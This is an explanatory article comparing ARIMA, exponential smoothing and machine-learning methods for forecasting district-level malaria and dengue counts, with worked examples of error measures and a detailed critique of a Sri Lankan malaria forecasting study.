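# Can One Forecasting Method Be Best in Every District? ARIMA, Exponential Smoothing and Machine Learning on Local Disease Counts

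## Local case counts, three kinds of forecasting method, and how forecasts are scored

Sub-national disease forecasting means estimating how many cases of an illness each province, district or ward will report in the coming weeks or months. Health ministries do this for malaria and dengue, which are mosquito-borne and seasonal, and for other illnesses such as diarrhoeal disease. The data are sub-national series, each of which is one place's weekly or monthly case counts in time order. A country with 25 districts that report monthly has 25 series, and they can differ greatly. One district may report thousands of cases every rainy season while its neighbour reports two or three a year.

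A ministry with such data has to choose between running one forecasting method everywhere and running a different method in each place. Most of the candidates belong to three families. ARIMA models forecast from a series' own past values, changes and errors. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving more weight to recent data. Machine-learning forecasters are general-purpose models, such as boosted trees or neural networks, trained to predict the next counts from earlier ones. All three are statistical methods as defined in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020), because they assume that future incidence will follow patterns already in the data. The main alternative, a mechanistic model, simulates infection and recovery, so it can produce outcomes that don't appear in past data, but it needs many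 more assumptions about the disease.

### From clinic registers to a district's count

In Zambia, staff at health facilities enter malaria cases in patient and laboratory registers, add them up each month on tally sheets and copy the totals onto a paper form, as *Documenting Trends in Malaria Data Reporting Accuracy Using Routine Data Quality Audits* describes. District health staff review the form and type it into DHIS2, health information software that more than 75 low- and middle-income countries use nationally, by DHIS2's own count. Zambia also has a weekly malaria system, in which facility staff enter the totals directly on a mobile device.

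The total covers more than the outpatient clinic. In Uganda, maternity wards, inpatient wards, antenatal clinics and community outreach visits also test for malaria. *Combination of different intervention strategies for malaria mosquito vector control in Uganda* describes how facilities summarise the results from all these points and submit them to the district, which consolidates them for the Ministry of Health.

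Every copying step can lose cases or count them twice. *From test result to surveillance record*, a 2026 review of malaria test data in African health systems, lists omission, duplication, arithmetic errors and transcription errors. It also cites a comparison in eastern Uganda in which several indicators in DHIS2 agreed poorly with the facilities' own documents. Many infected people also never reach a clinic, and Lauer and colleagues note that surveillance systems typically capture only a fraction of all cases. Forecasting methods therefore predict the reported count. A facility that sends no form lowers that count just as a real fall in malaria would, which is one reason missing reports can affect which method does best.

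### What officials do with a forecast

The second edition of WHO's *Malaria surveillance, monitoring and evaluation* (2025) treats local surveillance data as the basis for allocating resources, targeting high-burden areas and anticipating outbreaks. Forecasts serve the same purposes a few weeks or months earlier. DHIS2's *Climate & Health at DAC2026*, an AI-drafted conference summary that carries a warning about possible errors, describes several working systems. In Laos, health data come in on Mondays, the system generates dengue forecasts on Tuesdays, and alerts go to provincial health offices that evening, although in June 2026 staff still had to start some steps by hand. Togo's health ministry calculated outbreak thresholds for each district from five years of malaria data and rainfall records. It used the resulting map to ask the Global Fund, an international financing body, for a fourth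 round of preventive malaria drugs in high-risk districts.

According to the same summary, if a country buys bed nets on a schedule of several years, an accurate forecast for next month cannot change where the nets go. The horizon, meaning how many weeks or months ahead a forecast is made, has to match a decision that someone can still make.

Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy harder to judge. Lauer and colleagues point out that if an alert triggers spraying that prevents an outbreak, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

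### Two baselines

Before any modelling there are two forecasts that cost nothing. The naive forecast repeats the last observed count. The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the count from the same month of the previous year. With $y_t$ for the count in month $t$, $T$ for the last observed month, $h$ for the horizon and $m$ for the number of periods in a year (12 for monthly data), they are

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}\ \ (h \le m).$$

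A method that cannot beat both of these in a district is not worth using there. DHIS2's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a February 2026 forecasting workshop in Kigali, lists the omission of simple baselines among common faults in forecast evaluation. It also recommends using something like a historical average when a series is too noisy, too short or too irregular to model. Many countries will have some districts with series like this.

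### ARIMA and SARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, and the model has one component for each part of that name. *StatModPredict* (Bleichrodt, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form.

"Integrated" refers to differencing. If a series drifts up or down, the analyst replaces each count with its change from the month before, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, and models the changes. The order $d$ is the number of times the analyst does this, usually zero or one.

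The autoregressive part is a regression on the last $p$ values. The moving-average part is a regression on the last $q$ errors, that is, on how far recent months departed from what the model predicted for them. Writing $z_t$ for the series after differencing and $\varepsilon_t$ for the random error, an ARIMA($p,d,q$) model is

$$z_t = c + \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p z_{t-p} + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t .$$

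The naive forecast is the special case ARIMA(0,1,0) with no constant.

SARIMA repeats all of this at the distance of a whole year. It has three further orders, $P$, $D$ and $Q$, for autoregression, differencing and moving averages on the same season in earlier years. The compact notation uses a backshift operator $B$, where $By_t$ means $y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t$ means the count twelve months earlier:

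$$(1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p)(1-\Phi_1B^m-\dots-\Phi_PB^{Pm})(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D y_t$$
$$=\; c+(1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q)(1+\Theta_1B^m+\dots+\Theta_QB^{Qm})\,\varepsilon_t .$$

A SARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,0) model for monthly data, with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant, forecasts this August's count as last August's count plus half the change in the count from last July to this July. If last July had 120 cases, last August 90 and this July 140, the forecast is 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 100.

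Software normally picks the orders. *Classical Time Series Models* (2026), another set of slides from the Kigali workshop, lays out the usual algorithm step by step. The algorithm first uses a statistical test to choose $d$. It then fits a few small models and compares them on the corrected Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. It keeps moving to neighbouring values of $p$ and $q$ until no neighbour scores better. A ministry that runs "ARIMA in every district" therefore uses the same procedure everywhere, but that procedure usually gives each district a different model, with its own orders and coefficients.

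The orders also determine the forecasts at longer horizons. Without a constant, forecasts from a model with $d=1$ level off to a flat line, and those from a model with $d=2$ follow a straight line indefinitely. With a constant and $d=0$, forecasts return to the historical mean. The uncertainty range widens faster at higher values of $d$.

### Exponential smoothing

University of New Mexico's *Exponential smoothing* dates these methods to the 1950s and 1960s. The simplest version suits series with no clear trend or season, according to *Simple exponential smoothing*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook. It keeps one number, the level $\ell_t$, and updates it every month:

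$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t .$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.3$ the latest month counts for 30% of the level, the month before for 21%, the one before that for 14.7%, and so on. At $\alpha=1$ the method becomes the naive forecast, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the forecast comes close to an average of the whole history. The forecast is the same at every horizon.

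Holt-Winters, the seasonal form, adds a trend $b_t$ and a set of seasonal factors $s_t$, each with its own smoothing weight. *Holt-Winters' seasonal method*, from the same textbook, gives the multiplicative version, in which the season multiplies the level:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = (\ell_t + h b_t)\,s_{t+h-m}\ \ (h \le m).$$

Write $a_t$ for last month's level plus last month's trend, which is the level that the method expected before the count for month $t$ came in. Each update is then a weighted average of an old value and what the new count implies. For the level it is

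$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}},$$

and for the trend and the seasonal factor

$$b_t = (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1} + \beta\,(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m} + \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{a_t}.$$

The first update divides the new count by the usual factor for that month, so a high July does not raise the level if July is always high. Suppose the level is 100, the trend is zero and July's factor is 1.4. The method then predicts 140 cases for July, and if the count is 140, the level, trend and factor stay the same. If August's factor is 1.1, the forecast for August is 110. An additive version, in which the season adds a fixed number of cases, suits districts where the seasonal rise is the same size whatever the level.

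Modern software groups the exponential smoothing methods as ETS models, named for error, trend and season. The error is either additive or multiplicative, while the trend and the season may each be additive, multiplicative or absent. Some trends also flatten out over time. The software chooses among the combinations using the corrected Akaike criterion, as it does for ARIMA.

The ARIMA and exponential smoothing families overlap. Simple exponential smoothing with smoothing parameter $\alpha$ gives exactly the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model without a constant whose moving-average coefficient is $\alpha - 1$. When smoothing beats ARIMA by a small margin in a district, the cause may only be the orders the software chose for the ARIMA model from a short series.

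### Trees and neural networks on lagged counts

A machine-learning method is trained on a table in which each row holds, for example, twelve consecutive monthly counts from a district as inputs and the next month's count as the value to predict. Eight years of monthly data from one district give 96 counts and therefore 84 rows.

A regression tree splits the rows by yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether last month's count was above 60, until each group of rows is small. Its forecast is the average outcome in the group that the new row falls into. A random forest fits many trees to random samples of the rows and averages their forecasts. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network takes weighted sums of the inputs, applies a non-linear function to them, and repeats this in layers. Training adjusts the weights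 to reduce the error.

An autoregressive model is the linear case of the same idea, with one fixed coefficient for each past month. Trees and networks can also represent conditional rules, for example that a rise of 20 cases leads to a large outbreak at the start of the rains but not in the dry season. They need many more examples to learn such a rule reliably, and 84 rows from one district are very few. To forecast more than one month ahead, analysts either feed the model's own forecasts back in as inputs or train a separate model for each horizon. Pretrained forecasting models, which are large neural networks already trained on many unrelated series, need little or no training on the district's own data.

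### One jump, three forecasts

Suppose a district has reported about 100 cases a month for a long time, and then reports 140.

If the level is 100 and the new count is 140, simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 moves the level three tenths of the way towards the new count, to 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 112. It then forecasts 112 for every later month.

An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a coefficient of 0.5 forecasts each monthly change as half the previous one. The last change was +40, so the forecast for the next month is 140 + 0.5 × 40 = 160. The forecasts for the following two months are 170 and 175, and later forecasts approach 180.

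A random forest whose highest training value is 140 cannot forecast above 140, because each tree's forecast is an average of counts from the training data. In practice it will forecast less. The group of rows with the highest inputs consists mostly of months near 100 followed by other months near 100, so its average lies somewhere between 100 and 140. Boosted trees have no exact ceiling because they add up corrections, but their forecasts also stop rising once the inputs pass the range of the training data. Training on month-to-month changes removes the ceiling on the count, and the forest could then add as much as the largest change on record, which here would take it to 180.

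| Method | Forecast for next month | Error if next month has 180 cases | Error if next month has 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| Simple smoothing, weight 0.3 | 112 | 68 | 12 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), coefficient 0.5 | 160 | 20 | 60 |
| Random forest, highest training value 140 | between 100 and 140 | 40 to 80 | 0 to 40 |

The ARIMA model is best if the count of 140 was the start of an outbreak. Smoothing or the forest is best if it was a blip, perhaps caused by a batch of late forms. Districts differ in how often a jump is the start of an outbreak rather than a blip, and that alone can make different methods best in different districts. How often each happens depends on the district's disease and its reporting, both of which can change.

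The same count of 140 has yet another interpretation if it came in July and July counts are always high, as in the Holt-Winters example. None of the versions in the table has a seasonal term, and a fair comparison of the families would include one in each.

### Local and pooled models

A local model is fitted to one district's series alone. A pooled model, often called "global" in the forecasting literature, is trained on all the districts' series together and applies the same fitted rule to every district. Analysts usually fit ARIMA and exponential smoothing locally and often pool machine-learning forecasters, so a comparison of ARIMA with boosted trees can in effect be a comparison of local with pooled data.

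*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that using a single rule for all districts need not be a handicap. For any set of local models, each forecasting its own series, there is a single function that takes in a whole series and returns the local model's forecast, provided no two series are identical. If two series are identical, a local procedure gives them the same forecast anyway, so a single function can still match it.

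The proof requires the function to have the full history as input, which matters in practice. If two districts both reported 10, 20 and 40 cases over the last three months, but the season peaks at 50 every year in one and at 500 in the other, a pooled model that takes only those three months as input must give both the same forecast. With the last two years as input, it can give them different forecasts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that pooled models should take more past values as input than local ones.

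Their second argument explains why pooling can help even when districts are unlike each other. It uses a standard bound from learning theory on how far the error on new data, $E_{out}$, can exceed the error on the training data, $E_{in}$, when the errors lie between 0 and 1:

$$E_{out} < E_{in} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta .$$

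Here $N$ is the number of observations and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of different functions that the procedure could have picked. A pooled procedure picks one function for all districts, while a local procedure picks one for each district, so the number of possible combinations multiplies. Suppose there are 25 districts with 96 months each, which makes 2,400 observations, with 1,000 functions to choose from and $\delta$ = 0.05. The square-root term is about 0.05 for the pooled model. For the local models, the number of functions is in effect $1{,}000^{25}$, and the term is about 0.19. A pooled model could therefore choose from $1{,}000^{25}$ functions before its bound became as loose as that of 25 simple local models. This is why large neural networks can work reasonably well on pooled data and very poorly on one district.

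The bound is of limited use as a guide for ministries. It covers only the gap between error on training data and error on new data, and local models may have lower training error because each is fitted to its own district. It also assumes that observations are independent, but case counts in neighbouring districts are correlated within a dengue season, so 2,400 district-months carry less information than 2,400 independent observations would. On benchmark datasets, though, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that even pooled linear models gave competitive accuracy with far fewer parameters than the simplest local methods.

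As a compromise, an analyst can pool within groups of similar districts, which gives each group its own rule. Pooled models are harder to maintain. *Forecast Quality* notes that staff can correct a local model that performs badly "surgically", while a change to a pooled model alters the forecasts for every district it covers. Before training a pooled model, analysts usually divide each series by its own average, because otherwise the few largest districts dominate the error that training reduces.

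### The rolling-origin test

A forecasting method can be tested fairly only on data that were not used to build it. A close fit to past counts is weak evidence that the method will forecast well, because a model with enough parameters can fit any series perfectly.

A rolling-origin test imitates real use by training a method only on data up to a past date, called the origin. The method forecasts the next few months, and the analyst records the errors. The origin then moves forward by one month and the process repeats. With 96 months of data and a first origin at month 72, the test yields 24 errors for forecasts one month ahead and 22 for forecasts three months ahead. Errors are best reported separately for each horizon, because methods that do well at one month may do badly at six. The ARIMA orders, the smoothing weights, the neural network's settings and every other choice should be made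 afresh at each origin, using only the data up to that date. If an analyst makes any of these choices using the whole series, the forecasts depend on data that would not have been available in real use.

Lauer and colleagues found that the best model depended on how they tested it. They forecast the yearly incidence of dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces and tried 202 model specifications on data from 2000 to 2009. The model that best fit the training data had 14 predictor variables. When they instead left out one year at a time and predicted it from the other nine, the best model had five. They then ran a rolling-origin test on 2010 to 2014, refitting every year, and a model with a single predictor beat the one with five. The single-predictor model's error was about 20% lower than that of a simple baseline, the median of the previous ten years in each province.

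In Thailand, only 75% of dengue haemorrhagic fever cases were reported to the health ministry within ten weeks, so forecasters there discarded the most recent twelve weeks of data. A forecast for four weeks from today then reaches sixteen weeks past the last usable count. Retrospective tests on today's corrected figures avoid this problem, so they make every method look better than it would have been, especially methods that react strongly to the latest count. Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend that surveillance systems keep dated snapshots of the data available at each point.

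### Measures of error

Write $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ for the error of one forecast, and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The two plainest measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac1n\sum|e_t| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum e_t^2}.$$

Both are measured in cases. RMSE squares the errors before averaging, so one miss of 20 weighs as much as four hundred misses of 1, and a few series can determine which method ranks best. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe a re-examination of a well-known forecasting competition in which five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. In a country with one large city and many rural districts, the city can dominate the rankings in the same way.

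MAE can also mislead, because the median of the possible outcomes minimises it, while the mean minimises RMSE. Suppose a ward reports no cases in six months out of ten and 10 cases in each of the other four. Always forecasting zero gives an MAE of 4.0, while always forecasting four, the true mean, gives 4.8, so MAE favours the method that always predicts no malaria. RMSE favours the forecast of four, which scores 4.9 against 6.3 for the forecast of zero.

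Relative error divides each miss by the observed count. Its usual average is the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum\frac{|e_t|}{y_t}.$$

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is easy to understand and puts districts of different sizes on the same scale. It works well enough on large counts. *Exploring different modelling approaches to forecast the community acute respiratory infections burden* (Boracchini, Canova and colleagues, 2025) reports a MAPE of 6.85% for exponential smoothing and 25.33% for SARIMA on monthly rates drawn from 1.4 million respiratory infections in Italian children. On small counts, however, a minor error can produce a very large percentage. An error of 4 cases is 1% of 400 but 200% of 2, and MAPE is undefined when the observed count is zero. MAPE also gives an advantage to methods that forecast low, because a forecast of 50 scores 50%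 when the true count is 100, while a forecast of 100 scores 100% when the true count is 50. *Forecast Quality* advises against using MAPE.

The mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced, divides by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{|e_t|}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}| .$$

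$T$ is the length of the training data. For a seasonal series, $m$ is the number of time steps in a year and $Q$ is the error of the seasonal-naive forecast. For a series without seasons, $m$ is 1. A MASE of 0.8 means that the average error was 20% smaller than the naive forecast's error in the training years. Because $Q$ comes from the training years, an unusually large outbreak in the test years can raise a method's MASE above 1 even if the method beat the naive forecast during the outbreak. The relative MAE that Lauer and colleagues prefer avoids this problem because it divides by a baseline's error over the same test months. MASE also cannot be computed for a district whose training data are all zeros, because $Q$ is then zero.

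Within one district, MASE divides every method's errors by the same $Q$, so it ranks methods exactly as MAE does. The scaling matters only when averaging scores across districts, where it keeps large districts from dominating the average.

All of these measures judge a single number. Officials who must decide how much stock to hold also need to know how bad a month could get, and forecasters increasingly supply ranges. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard for scoring such forecasts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give its definition. For one range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

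$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the observed count $y$ falls outside it, and the penalty is steeper for ranges that claimed more certainty. The WIS combines $K$ such ranges with the median forecast $m$:

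$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Lower scores are better, and the unit is again cases. Suppose a forecast has a median of 112 and an 80% range of 90 to 140, and the actual count is 160. The interval score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250, and the WIS is (24 + 25) / 1.5, or about 33. A forecast with the same median and a wider range, 60 to 190, scores about 25, because its range included 160. If the count had been exactly 112, the narrow range would have scored 3.3 and the wide one 8.7. A forecast with no range scores its absolute error, here 48, so the WIS can directly compare methods that give ranges with methods that do not.

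Even among measures for uncertain forecasts, the choice can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed need, one centred on 60 and widely spread, the other centred on 80 and tighter, when the true figure turned out to be 190. The forecast centred on 60 does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability each forecast gave to exactly 190. On the WIS, the forecast centred on 80 does better because more of it lay close to 190. It scores 88.9 against 105.3, using the values that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) later supplied in *Correction*.

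A gap between two methods' average scores may be due to chance. The Diebold-Mariano test takes the differences between the methods' errors on the same dates and checks whether their average is further from zero than chance would explain, allowing for correlation between neighbouring dates. Bracher and colleagues warn that the test has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many places at once, such as a ministry's forecasts for dozens of districts.

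### How the measure can reverse the ranking

Suppose three observed counts are 2, 2 and 100. Method A forecasts 2, 2 and 80, and Method B forecasts 6, 6 and 98. A is off by 0, 0 and 20 cases, and B is off by 4, 4 and 2.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 6.7 | 3.3 | B |
| RMSE | 11.5 | 3.5 | B |
| Mean relative error | 7% | 134% | A |

B's MAE is half of A's, but its relative error is about twenty times as large. Both figures are correct. B's relative error comes almost entirely from the two small counts, where it forecast 6 cases and the actual number was 2, while A's MAE comes entirely from the large count, which it missed by 20 cases.

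If the three numbers come from three months in one district, B is probably the better method for a drug store, because the store runs out of stock in the month with 100 cases. MASE and MAE give the same ranking here, as they always do within a single district.

Now suppose the three numbers are for one month in three different districts. A is exactly right in two of them, so it beats B in two districts out of three. A also has the better MASE: if the naive forecast's average error had been 1 case in each small district and 30 in the large one, A would score 0.22 and B 2.69. But B missed by only 10 cases in total, while A missed by 20. A ministry moving treatment courses between districts would want B. One watching for malaria's return to nearly malaria-free districts would want A, because B would have raised a false alarm in both small ones.

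## Sri Lanka: malaria in 25 districts

Confirmed malaria infections in Sri Lanka fell from 264,549 in 1999 to 198 in 2007 (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012, *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*). The last locally acquired case was in October 2012, and WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016 (Cousins, 2017, *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria*). Before that, the health ministry's Anti Malaria Campaign had collected monthly counts from every district for decades. *Models for short term malaria prediction in Sri Lanka* (Briët, Vounatsou and colleagues, 2008) used the counts for 1972 to 2005 to compare ARIMA, SARIMA and exponential smoothing in each of the 25 districts.

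Briët and colleagues found that the best model varied strongly between districts and concluded that Sri Lanka needed regionally specific models. Their tables support a weaker conclusion. Most of the differences between methods are small, and the researchers' way of choosing the best model exaggerates them.

### Blank records and true zeros

Each month, health facilities reported how many blood films they had examined for malaria and how many were positive. The campaign added up these counts for each medical officer of health area, a subdivision of a district. Zero or blank values made up 14.9% of the area records. Such a record could mean that nobody had come for a test or that the report had never arrived.

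Briët and colleagues used the number of films examined to tell missing reports from true zeros. They fitted a SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) model to the logarithm of that number and looked for months when it was implausibly far below the model's prediction. An area that usually examines 300 films and has none in one month probably failed to report, while an area that usually examines two or three may have had a true zero. This check identified 0.44% of records as missing, in addition to the 0.95% already marked "not received". They therefore treated nearly all the zeros and blanks as true zeros.

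To fill a gap, they forecast the number of positive films from the months before it. They then reversed the series, forecast the same month from the months after it, and averaged the two results. They treated 26.1% of the data as missing in Mannar, 8.9% in Vavuniya, 5.4% in both Jaffna and Ampara, and 2% in both Kilinochchi and Trincomalee. They filled the gaps before testing any method, so the test in Mannar partly measured how well each method could predict the output of a SARIMA model. This probably favoured SARIMA there.

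### Ninety ARIMA-type models and two smoothing models

All the methods worked on the logarithm of the count plus one. The ARIMA models used one round of differencing and up to two autoregressive and two moving-average terms, which gives nine combinations. Briët and colleagues then added the season in one of three ways:

- SARIMA's seasonal terms;
- a fixed effect for each calendar month;
- two smooth waves, one repeating every year and one every six months.

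The study compared 90 ARIMA-type models in each district. Of these, 72 came from the SARIMA grid, including nine without a seasonal term. Another nine used the monthly effects, and nine used the waves. One of the 90 was the naive forecast, ARIMA(0,1,0).

Briët and colleagues tested two forms of exponential smoothing, Holt-Winters with and without a seasonal component. They also tried a simple seasonal adjustment formula that had beaten SARIMA in an earlier Ethiopian study but did worst in Sri Lanka.

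They estimated every coefficient and smoothing weight on the data from January 1972 to December 1987. They then made forecasts one to four months ahead for 1988 to 2005, feeding in each new count as it came but never re-estimating the coefficients. The score was the mean absolute relative error, with one added to the observed count so that a month without cases did not mean dividing by zero:

$$\frac1N\sum\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t+1}.$$

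The best model for each district and horizon was the one with the lowest score. The table gives the lowest score from each model family in each of nine districts.

| District | ARIMA type, 1 month | Smoothing, 1 month | ARIMA type, 2 months | Smoothing, 2 months | ARIMA type, 4 months | Smoothing, 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anuradhapura | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Colombo | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
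| Polonnaruwa | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Batticaloa | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Galle | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Trincomalee | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Mullaitivu | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.58 | 2.38 |
| Mannar | 1.16 | 1.41 | 0.97 | 1.74 | 1.18 | 1.78 |
| Vavuniya | 1.22 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 2.82 | 1.48 | 2.19 |

The best one-month forecast in the country came from Holt-Winters in Anuradhapura, with a score of 0.22, meaning that it missed by about 22% of the observed count on average. The ARIMA family had the lower one-month error in 21 districts and tied with smoothing to two decimal places in Colombo, Matara and Trincomalee. But the one-month errors of the two families were within 0.02 of each other in 14 of the 25 districts. Over all four horizons, smoothing was clearly ahead in six of the 100 combinations of district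 and horizon.

Whether a model included a seasonal component often mattered more than which family it came from. In Anuradhapura, where malaria is strongly seasonal, Holt-Winters had a one-month error of 0.22 with a seasonal component and 0.34 without. At four months the errors were 0.53 and 1.22. In Badulla the seasonal version did worse, at 0.54 against 0.46. Smoothing without a seasonal component had the lower one-month error in 12 districts.

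The best ARIMA-type model took 21 different forms across the 25 districts for forecasts one month ahead. In Colombo, the best form was ARIMA(0,1,1) at one month, ARIMA(1,1,2) at two, a model with a seasonal term at three and ARIMA(0,1,1) again at four. This variation would be expected if many forms scored almost the same, and Briët and colleagues note that an extra term often brought only a marginal improvement.

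### Conflict, missing records and very low counts

The worst results came from the north, where government forces fought the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam. According to Abeyasinghe and colleagues, the war lasted from 1983 to 2009 and was concentrated in eight districts. Most of the training years therefore preceded the war, and most of the test years fell during it.

Conflict probably made the forecasts worse by making the records irregular. *Use of a public-private partnership in malaria elimination efforts in Sri Lanka* describes mass displacement and poor access to diagnosis in the Northern and Eastern provinces, which reported about 70% of the country's cases from 2000 to 2008. A general lack of testing is a less likely explanation. Abeyasinghe and colleagues found that in 2000 the conflict districts took blood films equal to 18.5% of their population, compared with 7.9% elsewhere.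 Forecasts were not poor in every district near the fighting. The one-month error was 0.42 in Jaffna and 0.37 in Ampara.

The share of missing records doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Mannar had by far the most gaps and one of the largest errors, but Mullaitivu's error also exceeded 100%, and it is not among the districts with the most missing data. A companion paper, *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* (Briët, Vounatsou and colleagues, 2008), describes Mullaitivu's malaria data as poor in quality, and figures that were recorded can still be unreliable.

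Like MAPE, this relative error penalises forecasts that are too high far more than forecasts that are too low, which makes such problems look larger. If malaria falls from 100 cases to 10 and the forecast stays at 100, the error is 818%. If malaria rises from 10 cases to 100 and the forecast stays at 10, the error is 89%. Forecasts are too high when reports are late or lost, but also when malaria really collapses, as it did in the conflict districts, where infections per 1,000 people at risk dropped from 71.5 in 2000 to 0.4 in 2005.

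Forecasting zero cases every month would score below 1.00 in any district, because each month's error would be the count divided by the count plus one. In Mannar, Vavuniya and Mullaitivu, the best of the 90 ARIMA-type models therefore did worse one month ahead than always forecasting zero. No health officer would want that forecast, so the scores in these districts are a poor guide to which method to use. In Vavuniya, seasonal Holt-Winters scored 3.93 two months ahead, 14.21 three months ahead and 4.11 four months ahead. A single month with no recorded cases and a forecast of 3,000 would account for nearly all of the 14.21.

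Galle, Kalutara and Nuwara Eliya had one-month errors of about 0.5 for a different reason. They have very little malaria. Galle and Kalutara are wet and their rivers flow all year, so the main malaria mosquito rarely finds the still pools it breeds in. People probably caught Galle's few recorded infections elsewhere, so past local counts are little help in predicting them. For 2005, the last test year, *Malaria in Sri Lanka* (Briët, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2006) reports no cases in Galle, 4 in Mannar, 5 in Mullaitivu and 448 in Anuradhapura.

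### Adding rainfall

Mosquitoes need water to breed, so rainfall might improve the forecasts. Briët and colleagues interpolated readings from more than 300 weather stations to get a monthly average for each district. They then added rainfall from one to four months before the malaria count to each district's best ARIMA-type model. They tried the monthly total, its logarithm, five bands of rainfall and, where daily data existed, the share of rainy days. They also tried versions with a separate effect for each calendar month.

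Adding rainfall reduced the forecast error by at least 2.5% in eight districts at one or more horizons, and increased it in others. The largest gain was in Trincomalee at three months, where the error fell by 9.2%, from 1.05 to 0.95. At one month only Mannar and Mullaitivu gained, by 5.2% and 2.6%. Adding last month's cases in neighbouring districts helped only in Mannar and Ampara. Briët and colleagues tried many versions of rainfall on the same test data, so some would have helped by luck and the real gains were probably smaller. They doubted that the gains justified processing rainfall data every month.

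*Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* helps explain why the gains were modest. In Anuradhapura and Puttalam, the correlation between rainfall and later malaria was as high as 0.5, but rainfall and malaria both follow the seasons. Once Briët and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern and the month-to-month persistence from the series, the correlation was above 0.15 in only five districts. A model with a seasonal term already captures most of what rainfall could add.

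The direction of rainfall's effect also differed by region. In the centre-west, malaria tended to rise after a dry February to June, probably because low rivers leave pools where mosquitoes can breed. In the drier north and east, malaria tended to rise after mid-year rain, which creates the breeding sites. A pooled model with one rainfall coefficient for all 25 districts would average these opposite effects.

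### Which conclusions survive the test design

Briët and colleagues chose the best models on the same 1988 to 2005 data they used to report the errors. This makes the best of 90 models look more accurate than it is, and it helps smoothing less because smoothing had only two versions to choose from. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe choosing models on a separate validation set, and the Sri Lankan series were long enough for one. Briët and colleagues could have fitted the models on 1972 to 1983, chosen among them on 1984 to 1987, and compared the chosen models on the later years.

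The 0.01 and 0.02 margins in favour of the ARIMA family are therefore weak evidence that it was better. The 21 winning forms at one month aren't evidence that ARIMA orders had to be chosen separately for each district. Smoothing's win in Anuradhapura is more impressive than its narrow margin suggests, because it beat 90 alternatives.

Fixing the coefficients for 18 years was also unlike real use, since a ministry would normally re-estimate them at least once a year. It may be one reason why SARIMA won most often, because SARIMA's seasonal terms keep drawing on recent years, while fixed monthly effects hold the seasonal pattern of 1972 to 1987 until 2005. Briët and colleagues expected lower errors in a working system that used the full series. They also warned that the low case numbers of the final years had no precedent in the data.

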